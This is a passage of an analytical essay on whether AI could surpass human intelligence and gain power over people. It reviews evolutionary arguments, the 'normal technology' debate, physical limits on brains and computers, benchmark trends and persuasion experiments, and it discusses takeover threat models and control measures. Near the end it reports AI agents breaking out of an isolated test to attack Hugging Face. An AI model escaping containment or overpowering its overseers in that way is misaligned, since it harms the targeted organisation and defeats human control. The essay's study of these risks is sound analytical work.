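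Deutsch would tell the clerk to use a computer. That is sensible advice, but it works only if the clerk gets the computer in time and can tell whether its answers are right. Deutsch also guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human mind. If he is right, such changes could let gorillas understand us, but nobody has made them, and people still decide what happens to the gorillas' forests.

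If Deutsch is right, Bostrom's quality superintelligence is impossible in the strict sense, because people with enough time and help could do any intellectual work that another mind could do. Speed and collective superintelligence would still be possible, and people could lose to either.

### Causes peculiar to evolution

Other critics argue that the first jump was sudden because of the way evolution works, and that AI developers work differently.

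Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution was hardly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, because they mainly needed skills such as finding fruit and getting on with their group. Simple changes to the chimpanzee brain that would have made it far better at technology could therefore go unused for millions of years. When such abilities began to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, evolution produced those changes quickly. AI developers, by contrast, look for useful abilities at every stage, so they should find easy improvements as they go.

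In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope offered a different explanation. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but their genes pass almost none of it to their young. As a rough illustration, a brain that adjusts itself once every waking second for 20 years makes about 420 million adjustments, while evolution makes one round of changes per generation. Before cultural transmission, nearly all of that learning was lost when the animal died. Language and imitation let people pass some of it on, so knowledge began to accumulate across generations. AI developers don't routinely discard what a system has learned, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate. Pope still thought that AI could advance very fast by other routes, such as AI systems doing AI research.

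Henrich describes a feedback in which culture and the ability to use it grow together. This could also produce a long wait followed by rapid growth, since an ape able to learn from books would gain nothing in a world without any. Language models started with an enormous store of human writing. Their ability to use it has improved from one version to the next, while the store itself has changed comparatively little. This feedback could start again only if AI systems added a great deal of knowledge of their own. They have already begun to prove new mathematical results.

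These explanations give less reason to expect a sudden jump, but machines could still overtake people gradually. To take invented figures, a system that starts at a tenth of human ability and improves by 50 per cent a year would pass people in under six years and be ten times as able in under twelve. A slow pace would not by itself protect people, just as gorillas would be no better off if humans had taken ten times as long to develop the tools that now threaten them.

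Christiano's explanation also depends on developers selecting for the abilities that would matter in a contest. They train systems to write, program and solve problems, but generally not to gain control. A dangerous ability could be a small step from the ones they do train, just as technology was a small step from what chimpanzees could do, and could appear quickly once it became useful. His argument therefore makes a jump less likely mainly in the abilities that developers watch.

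James Miles, in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* (2024), argues that evolution has reached a ceiling on Earth and every other planet. He relies on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted eight major transitions in the history of life, including DNA, sexual reproduction, insect colonies and, most recently, human language. According to Miles, shared ideas then let people live in groups far larger than genes could hold together, and natural selection stopped favouring cleverer people. He concludes that intelligent aliens would also have an average IQ of about 100.

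Psychologists set the average human IQ score at 100, so that average doesn't show where a ceiling on intelligence might be. Miles also doesn't show that selection for intelligence had to stop when culture began. Even if it did, his ceiling would apply only to minds that evolve naturally. Engineers can keep improving a machine whether or not intelligence helps anyone have more children. Miles takes advanced AI seriously and fears that systems built by imitating evolution would lack compassion.

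### People with AI tools

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the usual comparison between species wrongly focuses on intelligence rather than power, "the ability to modify one's environment". In their view, technology made people like Grace's Bob more powerful than people like Alice, and AI is one more such technology. They therefore think an AI system should be compared with people who have AI tools of their own, and they see no useful sense of "intelligence" in which the AI would surpass those people.

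Unlike gorillas, who could never use humans as tools, people can use AI. If every improvement in AI also makes people more powerful, premise 4 may fail even though machines keep getting better.

But *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply by oliviahelens, calls the claim approximately "true by construction". Narayanan and Kapoor define the unit as a human plus an AI, so any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human. A gorilla with humanity's full help could fly to the Moon. Gorillas are weak because humans do not take orders from them, so the comparison with tool-using people assumes that AI systems will keep taking orders from us.

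Narayanan and Kapoor defend that assumption. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* centers the disagreement on a diagram from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which shows how more capable AI could lead to a loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep a very capable system from becoming powerful, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead keep it from becoming powerful, using audits, monitoring and ordinary security rules, such as giving each program access only to what it needs.

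*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level but doubts that AI will stay there. It compares the problem to espionage. An ordinary company can protect itself from most fraud with spam filters and good passwords, but an intelligence agency facing a hostile state also has to worry about the loyalty of its own staff. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) likewise objects that AI is "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet. The spy comparison is apt only if AI systems become capable opponents with access to things that matter, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor hope to prevent. But companies that give their systems less access may lose business to companies that give them more, so the controls need to be effective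 and also stay in place under competitive pressure.

People with tools must also keep contributing something the tools lack. Chess shows how that contribution can disappear. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov promoted *centaur chess*, in which a person and a computer play as a team, and he maintained until at least 2017 that such teams beat the strongest computers. According to oliviahelens, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Suppose a program finds the best move 99 times in 100, and its partner overrules it five times, once to correct its only mistake and four times when it was right. The team then finds the best move 96 times. As programs improve, the human can avoid making the team worse only by agreeing with them.

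Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess but think chess is unusual. In slides with the same title as their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability. Chess has a computational limit, which a faster machine can overcome, while writing has intrinsic limits and medical research is limited by existing knowledge. He holds that "most tasks aren't like chess". On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict in the essay that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits performance at both tasks and that people are already close to the limit.

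AI Futures Project agrees that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be but sees no reason to place that limit at the human level. Forecasting has improved repeatedly within living memory. Philip Tetlock's research identified a small group of "superforecasters" who did better than anyone before them, and later methods of combining forecasts did better still. After each improvement, an observer could have mistaken the new record for the limit. According to oliviahelens, people had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy in predicting the structure of proteins before DeepMind's program AlphaFold reached about 90 per cent.

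These examples show that people are bad at recognising their own limits, but not that every field has as much room for improvement as protein structure prediction. Nobody will ever predict fair coin tosses more than half the time, and some elections may be nearly as hard. Persuasion looks like a more doubtful example of a field where people are already near the limit, since a 2025 experiment found GPT-4 more persuasive than people in short debates when it knew a little about its opponents. But changing an opinion is easier than getting people to act against their own interests, so the experiment doesn't directly test the prediction.

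The limit on knowledge is harder to dismiss, because even a faster mind cannot learn in an afternoon whether a drug is safe to take for ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that much of the delay therefore came from how inefficiently the cars learned. That is a fair point about cars, but an AI that learned more efficiently would still need some drug trials.

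Narayanan and Kapoor expect much of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. When machines replaced muscles, people could still work with their brains. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the question of what would be left for them once machines take over brainwork too. Supervision is a good answer if the supervisors can judge what they approve. A company director who cannot read accounts can legally reject them, but will in practice sign whatever the accountant recommends. People could likewise keep every formal power over AI and still approve whatever it recommends because they cannot judge it.

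### Candidates for another threshold

The replies so far show only that a second jump hasn't been ruled out. Soares has been impatient with people who treat the matter as closed. In a 2022 essay he argued that animals' records for airspeed, altitude and cargo weight began rising much faster once humans arrived. He complained that critics explain this away, for instance by saying that humans got their power from the invention of culture and that nothing inside our culture could beat it. He declined to argue further, and remarked that not believing in a hard problem is a sure way to avoid working on it.

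He is right that culture could explain the human jump and that a similar development could still follow. But his examples are weaker than they look. Aircraft did not outpace a diving falcon until the 1920s, although human brains had changed little for tens of thousands of years. Millions of people, rather than one exceptional individual, contributed the knowledge, metal and fuel. The sharp rise in the airspeed record is therefore good evidence of what a large, connected group can do, but poor evidence that a single clever machine would rapidly become more capable by itself.

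Miles uses Maynard Smith's list of transitions to argue for a ceiling, but it better supports another threshold. The transitions involved profound changes in how living things store and pass on information, and language was the eighth. Machines might change this again by copying themselves, sharing memories or altering their own design. But biologists drew up the list by looking back for important changes, so we can't use it to estimate how likely a ninth is.

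The number of trained minds could rise suddenly, because the computers used to train a model can then run many copies of it. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and running it takes about two. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If training lasted 100 days, the same computers could then produce about ten million tokens a second. That is enough to run a million copies at ten tokens a second each on the day training ends, although real computers would run them less efficiently than this estimate assumes.

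Copying a model produces a jump in numbers, though the new copies mostly replace copies of a slightly weaker model. It is less clear whether numbers alone bring a jump in ability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention Google's claim in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system, reportedly from a single prompt. Even taken at face value, this is a large gain in how much work gets done without people, on a kind of product that people have been building for decades. There is therefore good evidence that copying brings a gain, but none yet that it brings a new kind of ability.

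**Shared memory** is the closest parallel to language, because it would change what one mind can pass to another. The writer Venkatesh Rao observes that his readers learn from his digested understanding but cannot add his raw experience to their own. Speech is also slow. Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) estimated that people convey about 39 bits a second, in languages as different as Japanese and English. An ordinary gigabit network connection carries about 26 million times as much.

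Two AI systems trained separately store what they have learned in different ways, so one cannot necessarily interpret data copied from the other. Combining systems works better when they have a common origin. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues (2022) took several image-recognition models that had all started from the same one and averaged their internal numbers. The resulting model was more accurate than the best of the originals, by less than one percentage point on the standard test. A single language model also learns from the writing of millions of people, which is already a form of pooling knowledge and one reason such models know so much. Pooling helps, but nobody has shown that it brings a sudden change like the one language brought.

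**Self-modification.** A person can write a better textbook but cannot redesign their own brain. AI systems that improved their successors might cross a real threshold, as a simple model shows. Suppose that the first doubling of ability takes a year. What happens next depends on whether each doubling makes the following one easier or harder:

| Each doubling takes | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
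|---|---|---|
| 80% as long as the last | 4.5 years | 4.9 years |
| as long as the last | 10 years | 20 years |
| 120% as long as the last | 26 years | 187 years |

In the first row, the total time stays under five years no matter how many doublings there are, so something outside the model, such as a chip shortage or a physical limit, must stop the process. The first and last rows differ by a small change in one number. Ability rises smoothly in all three rows. AI Futures Project, which expects self-improvement to transform the world within about a decade, stresses that its model has no discontinuities. It compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to play a gradually larger part in AI research, so both sides expect continuous progress and disagree about how steep it will be.

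The evidence on steepness is mixed. Computers have helped to design better computers for decades, but Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up the traditional doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The problems got harder about as fast as the tools improved, which puts chips near the middle row. AI systems now do far more of the work themselves. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90 per cent of its own code, according to oliviahelens. That is evidence that programmers produce software faster. To show that AI research had moved into the top row, someone would have to measure several successive doublings of ability and find each one shorter than the last, with no matching increase in the money and chips used.

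## Other grounds for expecting machines to exceed human intelligence

Some reasons to expect machines to exceed human intelligence do not depend on comparing humans with gorillas. The narrower form of premise 3 is that machines could surpass people at every ability that matters in a contest for control. Evolutionary history and physics both offer evidence about how far ability could exceed the human level. Machines have also surpassed people at enough tasks to provide a track record.

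### The minimum-species argument

Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book that humans are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads' *Superintelligence Quotes*). He thought humans held that position because they reached it first, not because they were especially well suited to it.

The blogger bternarytau argues in *How intelligent are we?* that evolution took about 50 million years and major structural changes to turn the brains of rat-like animals into those of chimpanzees, but only about 5 million years and minor changes to get from there to human brains. Intelligence was therefore probably still rising when farming began about 12,000 years ago, and civilisation then developed much too fast for evolution to keep up. If a less intelligent ancestor could have started a civilisation, it would have done so, and its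 descendants would now be asking how intelligent they are at that lower level. Any species in a young civilisation is therefore close to the minimum intelligence needed to start one, and it would be an odd coincidence if that were also the maximum that physics allows.

Farming has existed for about a quarter of 1 per cent of those 5 million years. If ability had risen at a steady rate throughout, evolution would have added almost nothing to it since farming began.

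It is doubtful that human intelligence was still rising. Skulls about 300,000 years old from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco held brains about as large as ours. The brain's rounder modern shape developed later, but nobody knows whether that change made people more intelligent. Even if intelligence had stopped rising, the evolutionary trade-offs that stopped it need not limit engineers.

The argument also assumes that a species starts a civilisation as soon as it is intelligent enough. People with brains capable of algebra lived for tens of thousands of years without farming. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that the climate of the last ice age was too dry and too changeable for agriculture. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the ice age ending, which suggests that the climate had prevented it. If so, humans could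 be well above the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. *Homo erectus* never had a long warm period as stable as ours, so we don't know whether it could have started a civilisation in one.

The more serious weakness is that the argument does not show how far above human intelligence the physical maximum lies. If starting a civilisation requires an ability of 100, the first species to start one will be close to 100 whether the maximum is 105 or 10,000.

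Human experts provide a firmer lower limit on how far machines could exceed human intelligence. The best mathematician, the best programmer and the best negotiator in the world are three different people. A system that matched each of them in their own field would be more capable overall than anyone who has ever lived, and running it faster would let it surpass each of them wherever speed helps. This requires only that one system can hold many skills at once, which language models already do to some extent.

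### Limits on brains and on computers

Some of the limits on human intelligence come from the biological material that brains are made of. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* describes several reasons why brains cannot keep growing. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its resting energy, or roughly 20 watts. The other great apes spend about 9 per cent of their calories on their brains, and have to forage for up to eight hours a day. Herculano-Houzel thinks that our ancestors could support more neurons only because they learned to cook, which lets the body extract far more energy from food.

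In larger brains, neurons also sit further apart, so their *axons*, the fibres that carry signals between them, must be longer. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes it only about 40 per cent faster. Wiring therefore takes up a larger share of a larger brain, leaving a smaller share for the cells that do the computing.

Brains could evolve smaller neurons instead, but noise limits how small neurons can be. A neuron fires when enough tiny protein gates in its membrane open, and heat alone can open one. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres would have so few gates that one accidental opening could set off a signal. The thinnest axons in the brain are already close to that size.

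Computers face versions of most of these limits, but at very different values:

| Limit | In a brain | In a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The skull, and a baby's passage through the pelvis | No equivalent; a computer can fill a building |
| Energy | About 20 watts, from food | Cost, supply and heat; a data centre that draws 200 megawatts uses as much power as ten million brains |
| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second | About 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
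| Wiring | Long connections take up space and energy | Traffic between chips takes time and energy |
| Noise | Very thin axons fire by accident | Very small transistors behave unpredictably |

An optical fibre can carry a signal 250 kilometres in the time the fastest nerve fibre takes to carry one 15 centimetres. But even light travels only 15 centimetres in a single cycle of a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second. A machine the size of a building therefore has to divide its work among parts that exchange messages sparingly, as large brains do.

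Scientific American warned that once parts of a transistor shrank below 10 nanometres, one stray atom of boron could change the transistor's behaviour. Chipmakers have since reshaped transistors so they depend much less on such atoms, but evolution can't start again with a different kind of cell.

Laughlin thinks brains are more likely to face diminishing returns on further investment than a hard limit. Computers show diminishing returns too. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing cut a language model's prediction error by only about 11 per cent. At that rate, halving the error would take about a million times as much computing. But small reductions in error have accompanied large gains in what the models can do, so it is hard to tell how fast the useful returns diminish.

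For some tasks, the unpredictability of the world limits how much intelligence can help. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere ten times as precisely extends the forecast by less than a week, however intelligent the forecaster is. Economies and wars may be hard to predict for similar reasons, in which case a superintelligence would gain less from its intelligence in predicting them than in mathematics.

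These arguments make it likely that ability gets harder and harder to increase, but they give no reason for the increase to stop at the human level. The food supply, the size of the birth canal and the chemistry of neurons determined that level, and none of these constraints applies to a computer.

### Chess

In chess, machines passed the best humans in the 1990s and kept improving. Elo ratings show by how much. After each game, a player's rating changes by

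*K* × (actual score − expected score),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, and *K* is 10 for leading players. A player 700 points below an opponent has an expected score of only about 0.017 per game, so a single draw would raise that player's rating by nearly five points.

Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating of 2,882 is the human record, was rated about 2,840 at the start of 2026. The best programs are rated around 3,650 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists. The gap of about 800 points is approximate because people and programs mostly play in separate pools, but if it is right, Carlsen would score about one point in 100 games against the best programs.

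Vinding infers from an estimated ceiling of 3,600 on chess ratings that there is little room above the best humans. He adds that computers needed about a million times more computing power to beat the world champion than to beat a novice. He accepts that chess is a limited game. Chess programs have already reached 3,600 on their own rating lists, so either the estimate was too low or those lists overstate the programs' strength.

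A ceiling on chess Elo ratings may be due more to draws than to a limit on intelligence. Most experts think perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If a perfect player drew 95 games out of 100 against a strong program and won the other five, it would score 0.525 points per game, which corresponds to a rating only about 17 points higher than the program's. Similarly, a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, but that isn't evidence of a limit on intelligence.

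The size of the gap between machines and humans in chess may be a poor guide to other fields. Chess has fixed rules, both players can see the whole board, and the winner is always clear. In business or war, people can change the rules, hide what they have, find allies or walk away. Chess programs do show that machines can exceed the human level in a difficult skill. They also show that a narrow ability can bring little power, since a program that beats every human player cannot stop anyone from switching it off.

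### Tests of broader ability

Recent AI systems have done well on much wider tests. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent.

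By then Epoch had corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and had cut Tier 4 to 43 problems, so the two scores come from slightly different tests. But even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible, the 2025 system would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest, so nearly all of the rise must be real. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, which means the tier can no longer distinguish the best current systems from better ones.

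Problems that no human has solved don't have this drawback. The blogger Zvi reported in *AI #196* (November 2026) that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers unproved since 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the proof holds, it goes beyond what any person had managed alone, though a person helped produce it.

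METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, compares them with people more directly. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and times them. It then fits a curve relating each system's success rate to these times and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

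METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and its successor, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. She does not take the second figure literally, because its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours.

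The interval is so wide because METR was running out of difficult tasks. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Since May, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some AI abilities are still growing exponentially, but the systems are weaker at work that needs judgment. METR asked the systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at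 scoring philosophical arguments.

Outside researchers have checked METR's time horizons, and the trend has held up better than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

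It is also unclear how much improvement a doubling of the time horizon represents. In a re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has a scale on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement. The distances between animals on Yudkowsky's line had the same problem, and better data on AI have not solved it.

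People also dispute whether AI progress is speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and found that its benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributes most of the acceleration to help from AI. It also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the scores cover easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders cannot judge the finding for themselves.

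Despite their faults, these measurements cover many cases, whereas human dominance is only one. Fithian's data alone include 26 systems, from weak to strong. The systems are not fully independent, because developers use similar methods and learn from one another. But some of them now outperform nearly everyone at tasks that people find very hard, so headroom in those tasks is no longer a conjecture.

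### Persuasion

Mathematics and programming suit computers because a computer can check the answers. Persuasion depends on other people and matters more directly in a contest for control. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint first released in June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters still lost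 after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and as briefly as a person. Normally it produced 294 words almost at once, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from how much information it could deliver. That advantage was enough to beat people, though it is closer to Bostrom's speed superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence.

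In the fourth experiment, each participant had a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI raised it by 21 pence. This result makes Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests harder to believe, but doesn't refute it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against anyone's interests.

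Most of the persuasive effect wore off. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

### From ability to effect

AI can succeed at a task without having a large effect outside it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the top of that range, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as it had before. People still had to decide what to make, check that it worked and find users.

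AI companies see a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

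Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that AI systems reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it well might be up to ten times as fast. METR says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate jobs, since most jobs involve other people and results that a computer cannot score. Naam also thinks progress on real work is much slower than the benchmarks suggest, although a doubling of success rates in seven months still shows progress.

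In persuasion, reach can matter more than skill. A system that persuades 14% of 1,000 people gains 140 supporters, while a campaign that persuades only 2% of 100,000 gains 2,000. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants were in a paid study, with a median conversation of 14 minutes, and that few people would give a stranger that much attention. Platforms can also limit an AI system's reach by demanding proof of identity. But an AI system can hold many conversations at once, so on platforms that allow it, it could have the advantage in reach as well.

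Computer security comes closer to a contest with a real opponent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what was supposed to be an isolated test. METR later reported that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face had strong reasons to keep intruders out, so the break-in is better evidence of power over people than any benchmark score. But OpenAI then moved to contain the agents, and breaking into a company falls far short of keeping control of it.

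Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that if AI systems keep improving their successors, the results could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Measured progress so far makes it quite likely that machines will surpass people at more and more tasks. For Cotra's forecast to come true, they would also have to turn those abilities into weapons, supplies and allies faster than people can respond, which no benchmark tests.
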